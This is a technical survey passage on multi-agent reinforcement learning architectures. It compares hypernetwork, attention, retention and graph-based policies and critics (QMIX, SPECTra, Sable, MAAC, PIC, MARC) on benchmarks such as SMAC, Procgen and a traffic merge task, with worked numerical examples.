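*Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compares network architectures by starting from a well-tuned QMIX and changing only the network each agent uses to estimate the value of its actions.

Their best design uses a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output serves as the weights of another network. Let $o_j$ be the features of unit $j$ as the agent sees it. A small shared network $w_{in}$ turns these features into a weight table made for that unit. The agent multiplies the features by the table and adds up the results:

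$$z = \sum_j o_j \, w_{in}(o_j).$$

The usual recurrent layers turn $z$ into a summary $h$. For each enemy $j$, a second hypernetwork then produces the weights that value an attack on it:

$$Q(\text{attack } j) = h \, w_{out}(o_j).$$

The sum makes $z$ permutation invariant, and the attack values are permutation equivariant. A simpler version selects weight matrices from a fixed set instead of generating them with hypernetworks.

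Hao and colleagues tested these designs on four SMAC maps, including three of the four on which agents with no observations fail. The hypernetwork did best. The version with fixed tables was second, closely followed by UPDeT, a policy built on self-attention. Plain QMIX did worse than these three, and a summing network and a graph network did worse still. The hypernetwork won all or nearly all of its battles on almost all of SMAC's hard maps.

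Network size doesn't explain the result. On the five-against-six map, the hypernetwork had about 73,000 weights, the attention network 96,000 and plain QMIX 30,000. Enlarging QMIX to 110,000 weights made it perform worse. The design also improved MAPPO, and it improved VDN on three SMACv2 maps.

Attention thus lost to another layer that treats units as a set, while some set layers lost to a plain network. Hao and colleagues blame the summing network's poor result on its limited capacity, since it applied a single weight table to every unit. With one table $W$,

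$$\sum_j o_j W = \Big(\sum_j o_j\Big) W,$$

so the network sees only totals. Two enemies with 20 and 80 per cent of their health look the same as two with 50 per cent each. This is a poor version of the *Deep Sets* design. The hypernetwork's input layer is a more flexible one, with $\phi(o_j) = o_j\, w_{in}(o_j)$.

Invariant networks have a second handicap, according to a theorem in the same paper. If the input layer ignores order and the output layer is an ordinary one, *every* output ignores order, including the attack values. Suppose one of two enemies is nearly dead. The summing network gives "attack slot 1" the same value whether that enemy occupies slot 1 or slot 2, so it must choose the wrong target in one of the two cases. Plain QMIX can learn to distinguish them. This is the incorrect symmetry that puts a lower bound on the error, and it probably explains why invariant networks lost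 to a network with no symmetry. When Hao and colleagues gave the summing network the hypernetwork's output layer, it overtook plain QMIX on the maps they tried but remained behind the full hypernetwork design.

A small experiment removes the problem of the output layer. Each network predicts the product of two whole numbers from 1 to 30. The mean squared errors were 1,401 for the summing network, 120 for the fixed tables, 49 for attention and 6 for the hypernetwork.

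The best possible guess from $x_1 + x_2$ alone has an error of about 1,492, because a total of 31 can come from 1 and 30, whose product is 30, or from 15 and 16, whose product is 240. The summing network seems to have learned little beyond the total. However, totals are enough if they include the total of the squares, as in the earlier example of speed differences.

The hypernetwork can easily produce a square by setting $w_{in}(x) = x$, so its lead over attention on this task may reflect that convenience more than any general superiority. But the experiment shows that a layer without attention weights can handle an interaction between two entities if it processes each one flexibly enough before adding the results.

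### One query instead of many

Park, Seong and Ko (2025), in *SPECTra*, accept that hypernetworks had outperformed self-attention, but bring attention back in a reduced form. They object that the hypernetwork embeds each unit independently and then adds the embeddings, so it can't focus on particular units when choosing an action.

That objection is only partly right. The hypernetwork can give a weak enemy large weights, and each unit's features in SMAC already include its distance from the observer. But the hypernetwork cannot lower one enemy's weight in response to a more dangerous one. Softmax does this automatically because its weights must sum to one.

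Ordinary self-attention compares a query from every unit an agent sees with a key from every unit. SPECTra uses only the agent's own query, so 40 units require 40 comparisons instead of 1,600. The network computes the value of attacking an enemy as the dot product of a query from the agent and a key from that enemy, which makes the attack values equivariant.

Most of the results are learning curves. In SMACv2 battles of ten against ten, SPECTra with a QMIX-style mixing network outperformed both UPDeT and the hypernetwork, with about half as many weights as UPDeT and about a third as many as the hypernetwork. At twenty against twenty, it still learned well, while UPDeT's performance dropped sharply. It also did well in simulated football.

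The QMIX version of SPECTra also has a new mixing network, which Park and colleagues credit with a significant part of the gain. The VDN versions allow a cleaner comparison because VDN has no mixing network to improve. With VDN, SPECTra matched or beat the hypernetwork in most battles with about half the weights. This supports using attention to reduce the number of weights, but the evidence that it raises the win rate is weaker.

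Park and colleagues also put full self-attention back into the VDN version, which then learned less well than the single-query version in five-against-five battles. The two versions also differed in that the full one averaged the outputs of all units, which can obscure the one that matters. In an example from the trained networks, SPECTra attacked a badly wounded enemy, while UPDeT gave more weight to an ally than to that enemy and moved instead.

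The two papers disagree about whether the hypernetwork can handle changing team sizes. Park and colleagues say it requires a fixed number of agents. Hao and colleagues trained it on battles with five soldiers a side, then continued training with twelve a side, where it learned faster than a network trained from scratch. The sum and the two hypernetworks accept any number of units, so the restriction probably comes from other parts of the implementation, such as agent labels.

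### Attention without the softmax

The Multi-Agent Transformer (Wen et al., 2022) uses attention among agents. Its encoder applies full self-attention to the whole team's observations. Its decoder then picks actions one agent at a time, using masked attention over the actions already chosen and attending to the encoded observations. Like other designs in which agents take turns, it solves the two-task game but requires communication.

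Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Sable*, call it the leading method for cooperative teams at the time and list two weaknesses: its memory use grows too fast for very large teams, and it can't take past observations into account. Their own method, Sable, keeps the encoder and decoder but replaces attention with *retention*. Queries, keys and values remain, and the softmax disappears. Within one time step, agent $i$ receives

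$$\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = q_i \Big(\sum_j k_j^\top v_j\Big).$$

The equality holds because there is no non-linear operation between the query and the sum. The network can therefore compute one table for the whole team, and each agent can read from it with its own query. For 512 agents, attention computes $512^2 = 262{,}144$ scores, whereas retention adds 512 terms to a table of fixed size.

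The three vehicles from the earlier example had queries 1, 0 and −1, keys 2, 1 and 0, and values 10, 20 and 30. In retention, their shared table is the single number $2 \times 10 + 1 \times 20 + 0 \times 30 = 40$, and the outputs before normalisation are 40, 0 and −40. Attention gave 14.2, 20.0 and 25.8. Retention weights can be negative, and because they need not sum to one, the output grows with the number of similar neighbours. A policy can therefore read traffic density from the output, which is lost in an attention average.

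The table also serves as memory. After each step, Sable multiplies it by a factor $\kappa$ below 1 and adds the new observations. With $\kappa = 0.9$, an observation from ten steps ago counts for about a third as much as a new one.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested Sable on 45 tasks from six environments. It ranked first on 34, and the Multi-Agent Transformer ranked first on 3. With 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second, and it maintained its performance with more than a thousand agents. Sable also keeps information from earlier observations, which the Multi-Agent Transformer does not, and this memory could account for much of its lead on tasks where agents see only part of the environment. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that retention handles relations better than softmax attention.

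Retention still fits Battaglia and colleagues' description of a relational bias because it applies the same rule to compare every pair of entities. It is also a summing network, in which $\phi$ multiplies two descriptions of the same entity. The proof that a summing network needs enormous width to imitate attention concerns shallow ReLU networks, which have no such multiplication built in. Sable's success is therefore evidence against the need for the softmax, but not against the need for pairwise comparison.

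*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces all three kinds of attention in the Multi-Agent Transformer with blocks that process the agents in sequence, carrying a running summary from one to the next. In the encoder, the blocks process the list in both directions. They depend on the order of the agents and never compare two agents directly, yet the modified model matched the original's performance. Either these benchmarks require little relational reasoning, or training can make up for the missing permutation symmetry.

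The decoders of the Multi-Agent Transformer and Sable also depend on the order of the agents, because each agent's action is conditioned on the actions chosen before it but not on those chosen after. Sable shuffles the agents during training so that it does not rely on a single order. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) proposes a multi-agent transformer that does not depend on this order.

### Too many links

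Full attention lets every entity influence every other, and softmax never makes a weight exactly zero. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen et al., 2026) tests whether this harms generalization in Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Each policy trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels it had never seen.

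Their starting point was Zambaldi and colleagues' design, with patches of the image as entities. To this they added a second set of queries and keys, $\tilde q$ and $\tilde k$, which determines whether a link exists at all:

$$\Pr(\text{link from } j \text{ to } i) = \sigma(\tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j + \beta).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how many links are open at the start. The network keeps each link with this probability and then applies attention to the links that remain.

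Information can take many routes through several layers, so the training procedure counts all the open routes from the inputs to the output. It then adds a penalty,

$$\left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open routes}}{\text{possible routes}}\right)^2,$$

with the target $\alpha$ set to 0.05 in the main experiments. The designer decides how sparse the graph should be, and training decides which links to keep.

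The table gives average scores on unseen levels for five of the ten games, with a plain convolutional policy for comparison.

| Game | Convolution | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 21.61 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 10.95 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 8.73 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 9.11 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 5.41 |

Sparse attention outscored full attention on all ten games, although in some the gap was tiny. Full attention scored lower than convolution on three, and by a wide margin on Chaser. Adding attention to a policy therefore does not guarantee better generalisation, even when the rest of the network and the learning algorithm stay the same.

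Horsch and colleagues argue that full attention picks up details that identify a training level but are irrelevant in a new one. In Dodgeball, the full-attention policy gave weight to distant enemies and parts of the walls, while the sparse one concentrated on the player's surroundings. They also tried using a separate network to mask parts of the image before attention, which brought little or no benefit on most games. The masking network takes the whole image as input, so it may mask the wrong parts on an unfamiliar level. In the first attention layer, by contrast, the rule for linking two patches uses only those two patches, and the network applies the same rule to every pair.

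The training scores complicate this explanation. In Dodgeball, full attention scored only 5.33 on the levels it had trained on, while sparse attention scored 13.24. In Maze, the scores were 5.78 and 9.77, respectively. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the training levels better. On new mazes, the sparse policy lost almost half of its training score. Finding a way through a maze requires nearly the whole image, so sparse attention can ignore little of it.

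SPECTra's advantage over UPDeT fits the same pattern, since its single query removes most of the links in advance. The Procgen policies control one player, and their entities are image patches, many of them empty background. A driving policy that receives a list of five nearby vehicles has far fewer irrelevant inputs, so removing links would probably help less.

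## Building relations into the policy or into the training procedure

The attention policies and hypernetworks of the last section relate entities when an agent chooses its action. A designer can also put the same layers in a critic, which is used only during training. The choice between building relations into the policy and building them into training therefore mixes two separate questions.

Methods differ in whether the network's structure fixes the relation or training only encourages it. Structure, such as the equal-weights rule in the two-vehicle example, constrains the network on every input, while a training objective or a set of examples, such as the reordered data, only encourages the behaviour on the data it covers. Methods also differ in whether the relation is built into the network that acts or into one that the designer discards after training.

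| | In the network that acts | Only in a network used for training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed by structure** | Attention policies such as that of Wright and Horowitz; hypernetwork agents in StarCraft | Critics built on attention (MAAC) or on graphs (PIC, MARC); the mixing network of QMIX |
| **Encouraged by objective or data** | An MLP policy trained with an auxiliary loss or on reordered observations | An MLP critic that sees all agents (MADDPG), with or without reordered data |

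The MLP critic belongs in the bottom row because its structure doesn't specify which inputs describe the same agent or make agents affect one another by a common rule, so it has to learn both from data. Auxiliary losses and reordered data can appear in either column, depending on which network they train. An auxiliary loss is used only during training, but the network keeps the weights it helped shape.

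One method can also belong in several cells. Wright and Horowitz use attention in both the policy and the value network, so their experiments do not compare the left column with the right.

### MADDPG, a critic that sees every agent

The model for most centralised critics is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). It extends a single-agent algorithm for continuous actions in which the policy $\mu_i$ returns one definite action instead of a distribution. Each agent has its own critic $Q_i$, because the agents may have different or even opposed rewards. Training repeats four steps:

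1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise added for exploration. The algorithm stores the observations $x = (o_1, \dots, o_N)$, the actions, the rewards and the next observations $x'$ in a memory.
2. For each agent $i$, it draws a batch of stored steps and computes a target, $y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$. The next actions $a'_k$ come from slowly updated copies of the policies, and $Q'_i$ is a similar copy of the critic. The copies keep the target from jumping at every update.
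3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error $\big(y - Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big)^2$.
4. It adjusts the actor along the average over the batch of
$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}.$$

The second factor in the last step is the slope of the critic's estimate. It shows whether a slightly larger $a_i$ would be better, given what the other agents did.

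Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that giving the critic every agent's action helps with the moving-target problem because changes in the policies then no longer alter the odds of each next state. This removes only part of the problem, since the critic also has to predict rewards from later steps, when the other agents will follow policies that are still changing.

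Even when the critic rates two cases correctly, the actor can learn only one response to both if they look the same to it. Suppose two vehicles do best when they accelerate equally, and the critic has learned $Q = -(a_1 - a_2)^2$. Vehicle 1 currently chooses $a_1 = 0.2$. If vehicle 2 chooses 0.8, the slope of $Q$ with respect to $a_1$ is $-2(0.2 - 0.8) = 1.2$, so vehicle 1 should accelerate more. If vehicle 2 chooses −0.4, the slope is −1.2, so vehicle 1 should accelerate less. When both cases are equally common and vehicle 1 can't tell them apart, the slopes average to zero and it stays at 0.2.

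Amato reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better. MADDPG's centralised critic, however, has been widely adopted.

### Critics built on attention or graphs

MADDPG's critic has an input slot for each agent, so it has the same difficulties with order and number as the padded MLP in the merge task. Iqbal and Sha replaced the slots with attention in a method called MAAC (multi-actor-attention-critic). The critic for agent $i$ computes

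$$Q_i(o, a) = f_i\Big(e_i,\; \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\big((W_k e_j)^\top (W_q e_i)\big).$$

Here $e_j$ is a learned summary of agent $j$'s observation and action, $v_j$ is the value vector computed from $e_j$, and $f_i$ is a small MLP. The attention scores are scaled, as in a transformer. The critics share the query, key and value matrices. Each policy is an ordinary network that takes only its own agent's observation as input.

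Iqbal and Sha compared MAAC with a MADDPG-style critic that used the same underlying learning algorithm and about the same number of weights. In one of their tasks, hunters collect coloured treasure and deliver it to the bank of the same colour. MAAC's average reward on this task, scaled to the possible range, was 17 per cent higher with 4 agents, 98 per cent higher with 8 and 208 per cent higher with 12.

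Fixing every attention weight at $1/(N-1)$ turns the weighted sum into a plain average. This version did about as well as learned weights in the treasure task. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, it scored −1.76, against −1.74 with learned weights and −2.09 for the MADDPG-style critic. For these two tasks, a critic that treats the other agents as a set was enough, and learning how much weight to give each one added little.

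In their third task, each of four "rovers" cannot see its surroundings and depends on messages from one of four "towers", with new pairs drawn each episode. The plain average did poorly. The learned weights came to favor the correct tower, although no training signal specified the pairs. The MADDPG-style critic also did well with eight agents but fell behind as the number of agents grew. Learned attention therefore seems most useful when an agent's reward depends on one other agent whose identity changes.

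Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019), in *PIC*, built a permutation-invariant critic without any attention weights. Each layer updates agent $i$'s features $h_i$ by

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(h_i W_{self} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \ne i} h_j W_{other}\Big),$$

which is the equivariant layer from *Deep Sets*, extended to several features per entity. After two such layers, the critic takes the maximum of each feature over the agents and converts the result into a value. If the team contains different kinds of agent, each agent's input also includes a learned label for its kind.

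The policies were the same two-layer MLPs in every comparison, so any difference must have come from the critic. The table gives the average reward when agents had to spread out over landmarks.

| Agents | MLP critic | Permutation-invariant critic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −356 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −436,215 |

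With three agents, the difference over five runs could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.19$), but it was statistically significant for every larger team. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of about 15 to 50 per cent across all their tasks, but in this task it ranged from 2 per cent with three agents to 69 per cent with fifteen. Reordering the agents in the MLP critic's training data helped little.

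The permutation-invariant critic also predicted values more accurately than the MLP critic, and its advantage grew with the number of agents. With 100 agents, it had 46,000 weights, while the MLP critic had 413,000.

Linking each agent only to its nearest neighbours made this critic worse. With fifteen predators chasing prey, the fully linked version scored 10,239, while the version with six neighbours per agent scored 3,163. Sparse attention helped the game-playing policies of the last section, but this critic has to predict a reward shared by the whole team, and distant agents affect that reward even when they are irrelevant to an agent's next move.

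### A critic that knows only left from right

MAAC and PIC treat agents as the entities. Utke, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL*, add the objects around them. Their critic, MARC, turns an agent's observation into a graph with six types of edge: left, right, top, bottom, adjacent and aligned. Each type $r$ has its own weights $W_r$, and a node $v$ with features $z_v$ becomes

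$$z_v' = \sigma\Big(W_0 z_v + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{|N_r(v)|} \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} W_r z_u\Big),$$

where $N_r(v)$ contains the nodes related to $v$ by $r$. The critic again takes a maximum over nodes, then combines the result with all the agents' actions. It receives no absolute positions or distances. A fruit four cells to the left therefore looks the same as one nine cells to the left.

The policies are again plain networks. In a grid game where eight agents must cooperate to pick up one fruit, MARC reached 99 per cent of the maximum reward after 590,000 steps. The next best method, MAAC, needed 7.3 times as many. With four agents and four fruits, MARC reached 81 per cent, and without retraining it still obtained 59 per cent with six fruits. The graph was no longer in use by then, so the plain policies must have learned something that carried over. These figures come from only three training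 runs per method.

Utke and colleagues also replaced the typed edges with an attention layer that weights entities without using spatial relations. This version reached 23.4 per cent of MARC's performance. Adding attention to the typed edges made no difference. The low score may be weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because MARC stores positions only in the edge types, and removing them may have left the attention layer with no information about where entities were.

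With three agents on a task with continuous positions and velocities, MARC scored 212.7 and MAAC scored 236.1. MARC's agents took one or two steps longer to reach their targets. Utke and colleagues suggest that relations such as "left" or "adjacent" are too coarse on their own for agents that have momentum and need to brake in time. InforMARL, also in the comparison, feeds a graph with distances to both the policy and the critic. It scored 193.5, below MARC and MAAC, which both have plain policies. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute InforMARL's lower score to where it uses the graph, but the result shows that a relational policy does not always score higher.

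### QMIX and the relations it rules out

The mixing network in QMIX also constrains how agents affect one another, and Utke and colleagues class it as a relational inductive bias for that reason. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) enforce the network's monotonicity condition by keeping its weights non-negative. A hypernetwork generates the weights from the full state, and an absolute-value function then removes any negative signs. Because the state enters the mixing network only through the hypernetwork, the team value can still rise or fall with the state in any way.

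Two agents with actions A and B show what this adds to VDN's simple sum. The team earns 0 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting sum predicts

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rashid and colleagues let one agent choose beforehand between this game and another that always gives a reward of 7. When trained with VDN, the agent chose the other game, because VDN estimated the best reward in this one at about 6.5. QMIX learned the payoffs correctly, so the agent chose this game and the agents received 8.

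If we change the 0 to 2, each agent should match its partner's choice of A or B. QMIX cannot represent these payoffs, because each agent's network has to rank A and B without the partner's choice as an input. It still finds the joint action with a payoff of 8. But in the earlier game where two agents must choose different tasks, the better action depends entirely on the other agent's choice, and no monotonic combination fits the payoffs.

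QMIX assumes that an agent's best action does not depend on what the others do in the same step. Unlike attention, which shares its learned parameters across agents, QMIX's mixing network has a separate set of weights for each agent's value, so what it learns about agent 3's contribution does not automatically apply to agent 4.

### What a centralised critic can teach

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that centralised critics, if accurate, provide neither the better coordination nor the steadier learning that researchers often credit them with.

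Let $h_i$ be everything agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and let $h$ and $a$ be the histories and actions of the whole team. A decentralised critic learns $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, the expected team reward given only agent $i$'s own history and action. This is the average of the centralised critic's values over everything agent $i$ cannot see:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

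The policy update multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$. It can therefore move outside the inner average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big].$$

On average, the two critics move the policy in the same direction. The centralised critic's updates vary at least as much as the decentralised critic's, because $Q(h,a)$ changes with the other agents' histories and actions, while $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ averages over them.

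Lyu and colleagues illustrate the variance with two people making breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the second person picks a drink at random, a decentralised critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5. A centralised critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so its estimate has a variance of 2.25.

Iqbal and Sha's MAAC reduces this spread by subtracting a baseline, which is the value that agent $i$ would get on average from its own possible actions with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the first person also chooses at random, the baseline is 1.5 when the drink is milk and 0.5 when it is vodka. Cereal then scores $+1.5$ with milk and $-0.5$ with vodka, so its mean score is 0.5 and the variance falls to 1. A decentralised critic with its own baseline of 1 gives the same mean with no variance.

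The *Climb Game* shows that a centralised critic can know the best joint action and still fail to steer the agents towards it. The team's payoffs are:

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's three actions give average rewards of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. The third action has the highest average reward, and the same is true for agent 2. A centralised critic's values include the reward of 11, but each agent's update averages over the other's choices. In the experiments, agents with either kind of critic settled on the third action and received a reward of 5. A single controller for both agents always found the reward of 11.

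A critic given the true state instead of the agents' histories can even push the policy in the wrong direction. In one test problem, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. After each has heard it twice on the left, they can be 99.9 per cent sure where it is, and opening the right-hand door together earns 19.93 on average. Under the policy that Lyu and colleagues examined, a critic given only the tiger's position assigns further listening a value of −18.175 whatever the agents have heard, because its input does not distinguish informed agents from uninformed ones. Giving the critic both state and histories removes this bias but adds still more variance.

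All these results assume that the critics have already learned the correct values. In practice, a centralised critic can be easier to train. In the breakfast game, it gets the same reward every time cereal is paired with milk, while a decentralised critic must average over many drinks and start again when the other person's habits change. Lyu and colleagues found no significant differences between critics on most of the benchmarks they tested. The critic that used both state and histories generally performed best despite its variance, because it learned values more accurately. Decentralised critics did better on tasks that reward stable policies.

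The theorem concerns the values a critic represents, so it applies equally to MLP and attention critics. An accurate relational critic would on average give the same update as an accurate MLP critic with the same inputs. The gains of MAAC, PIC and MARC must then come mostly from learning the values faster or more precisely, which fits the lower prediction errors that Liu and colleagues measured. The three methods do not match the theory exactly, since they learn partly from old experience and their policies see only the current observation.

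### The argument for relational policies

Wright and Horowitz argue for building the relations into the policy itself, because an agent's best action depends on the other agents. A centralised critic is not available when the agent acts, but a policy that attends to the other agents can still use its relations to them. An ordinary single-agent algorithm is enough to train such a policy.

Good actions depend on the other agents, which is a reason to let the policy observe them, but a plain policy can also respond to them, as the padded MLP in the merge task does. The plain policies of Liu and colleagues received the relative positions of up to five nearby agents in the landmark task, even in teams of 200. However, an MLP does not apply a shared rule to all its neighbours and cannot accept more of them than it has slots for. The reasons to use attention are faster learning and the ability to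 handle teams of varying size.

The critic's absence at execution is also less decisive than it sounds, because its influence remains in the policy's weights. But the theory of centralised critics supports Wright and Horowitz here, because that influence is averaged over whatever the policy cannot see. If two situations call for different responses but look identical to the agent, no critic can train it to respond correctly to both. Where the agent's own observation distinguishes them, a good critic may be enough.

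When a relation depends on another agent's information, a policy that keeps the relation at execution must obtain that information. In the merge policy, vehicle $i$ attends to the observations of other vehicles, which must reach it through sensors or a radio link. Wright and Horowitz assume this information is available, whereas Utke and colleagues designed MARC for settings, such as underwater robotics, where communication takes too many resources or is too insecure.

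Wright and Horowitz show that the links need not be reliable, because deleting up to 80 per cent of them at random during training reduced reward only a little. This is useful for anyone building such vehicles, but it also weakens the argument. If a vehicle can lose most of what the others send and drive almost as well, the merge task may not depend much on shared observations.

The claim about ordinary algorithms rests on a short lemma. Given the state, each vehicle's action depends only on the observations it receives, so the probability of the joint action is a product:

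$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid \{o_j : i \text{ receives information from } j\}\big).$$

The training algorithm, PPO, uses the ratio of an action's probability after an update to its probability before. Multiplying the vehicles' action probabilities together gives one such ratio per time step, whether there are five vehicles on the road or seventeen, so PPO needs no changes to handle several agents.

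With larger teams, this convenience leaves less room for each vehicle's policy to change. PPO's objective gives no incentive for further change in the same direction once the joint ratio leaves a narrow range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If every vehicle's action becomes 2 per cent more likely, the joint ratio is $1.02^5 \approx 1.10$ for five vehicles, which is within that range, but $1.02^{17} \approx 1.40$ for seventeen, which is outside it.

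Single-agent training does not require attention, since independent PPO trains plain policies in the same way. Wright and Horowitz's value network gathers information from all the vehicles, so their training still has a centralised critic. They suggest that each vehicle could instead estimate the value from the vehicles it can observe, but leave this for future work. Their argument still establishes that a relational policy needs no special mixing network or multi-agent objective, which makes it simpler to build than QMIX.

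### Information and structure

A policy that attends to other agents' observations differs from a plain local policy in its *information* (it takes more variables as input) and its *structure* (it favours some functions of those variables over others), and these two differences have different effects.

Extra information can raise the best achievable reward and can never lower it, because a policy is free to ignore part of its input:

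$$\max_{\pi(a_i \mid o_i,\, o_j)} J \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(a_i \mid o_i)} J,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Structure works the other way. With the input held fixed, it only removes functions that a sufficiently large MLP could have represented, so it cannot raise the best achievable reward. Its benefit is that the agent may find a good policy sooner, or one that works in new situations.

Another game from Lyu and colleagues isolates the effect of information. Each of two agents sees the result of its own coin toss and must guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. Each guess is right half the time whatever the agents do, so the expected reward is always 0, and no critic, auxiliary loss or relational layer can change that. If the agents share their observations, they can earn 10 every time, and even a very simple MLP would learn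 to do so.

Separating the effect of the policy's architecture from the effect of the information it receives would require training an MLP and an attention network with the same algorithm and critic, each once with only the agent's own observation and once with every agent's. The StarCraft comparisons between QMIX agents with plain and hypernetwork layers hold the observation fixed, so they test the architecture. The comparisons in which two relational critics, MAAC and PIC, beat MADDPG-style critics likewise hold the critic's input fixed and test its architecture.

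The padded MLP that Wright and Horowitz used for comparison received data on every vehicle that fit in its input slots. Their attention policy therefore had no extra information to explain its better results, except on roads with more controlled vehicles than slots. On those roads, the policy's structure determines how much information it can use, so the effects of structure and information cannot be fully separated.

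Comparing an attention policy that uses shared observations with plain local policies trained with a centralised critic comes closest to the choice a designer faces, but it changes both the information available to the agents and the structure of the policy. If the attention policy outperforms the local policies, an MLP given the same shared observations might have done so too.

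## Tests of attention inside the policy

Wright and Horowitz tested their attention policy on the merge task and compared it with a padded MLP that controls all the vehicles at once. Their policy has a single attention layer, which differs from a standard one by including learned vectors for each kind of neighbour.

### The policy and value networks

Let $c(i,j)$ be the kind of neighbour that vehicle $j$ is to vehicle $i$, such as "next controlled vehicle ahead". Each kind $c$ has two learned vectors, $a_K^{c}$ and $a_V^{c}$. The layer adds the first to the sender's key and the second to its value:

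$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\left(x_j W_V + a_V^{c(i,j)}\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{x_i W_Q \left(x_j W_K + a_K^{c(i,j)}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{16}}\right).$$

The sum covers every vehicle from which $i$ receives information, including $i$ itself.

In the earlier example with three vehicles, A's query and B's key were both 1, and A gave B 24 per cent of its weight. Suppose B is directly ahead of A and the key vector for that kind of neighbour is the number 2. Adding this to B's key makes it 3 when A is the receiver, which raises B's share to 71 per cent and A's output from 14.2 to 17.8. B is a different kind of neighbour to C, so its key can change by a different amount when C is the receiver. The value vectors mark each message with the kind of neighbour that sent it. The kinds depend on the order of the vehicles along the road, so reordering the simulator's list still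 changes nothing.

The main version distinguishes seven kinds of vehicle by position: the vehicle itself, the nearest and second-nearest controlled vehicles ahead, the nearest and second-nearest behind, all those further ahead, and all those further behind. With four heads of 16 units, each kind needs $4 \times 2 \times 16 = 128$ learned numbers, so the seven kinds add 896 to the 960 weights in the query, key and value tables.

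The four heads together produce 64 numbers for each vehicle, which pass through a fully connected layer of 64 units that all vehicles share. A final shared layer outputs the mean and log-variance of the normal distribution from which each vehicle draws its acceleration. Unlike a transformer, the network does not add a vehicle's original attributes back after the attention layer.

The vehicles draw their accelerations independently, which lets ordinary PPO train the policy. This version of PPO also uses the policy's entropy, which measures how random it is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an update has moved the policy. Both are easy to compute because independence makes them sums over the vehicles.

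The value network has the same design as the policy network except for its last step, which takes the maximum of each feature over all vehicles and uses a fully connected layer to turn the result into one estimate for the whole road.

### Results on the merge task

Wright and Horowitz trained both designs on the smallest version of the task, with at most 5 controlled vehicles, and the largest, with at most 17. The MLP had two hidden layers of 64 units. They kept the benchmark's PPO settings, except that they updated the policy every 20 simulated episodes instead of every 50. Each learning curve averages ten runs with different random seeds.

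The attention policy earned more reward on both versions, and its lead was larger with up to 17 vehicles.

They then reduced the number of kinds on the larger version. With three kinds, a vehicle distinguishes only between itself, the vehicles ahead and the vehicles behind. With one kind, it treats every sender alike, including itself. All three policies eventually reached about the same reward, but those with more kinds learned faster and varied less between runs.

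Wright and Horowitz attribute the faster learning to a more informative relational bias. But distinguishing kinds of neighbour also gives the policy more information. A vehicle's five observed numbers are speeds and gaps, not its position on the road, so a policy with one kind of neighbour has no direct way to tell whether a message came from ahead or behind. The comparison shows that knowing the vehicles' order speeds up learning, but that the policy can eventually do about as well without it.

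The last experiment used three kinds of vehicle, and links between vehicles were deleted at random, with a new draw at every time step. The policies were trained with these deletions, so they could adapt to them. Deleting 80 per cent of the links lowered the final reward slightly but significantly compared with deleting 20 per cent or none ($p \approx 0.01$ for both). No other pair of deletion rates gave significantly different rewards.

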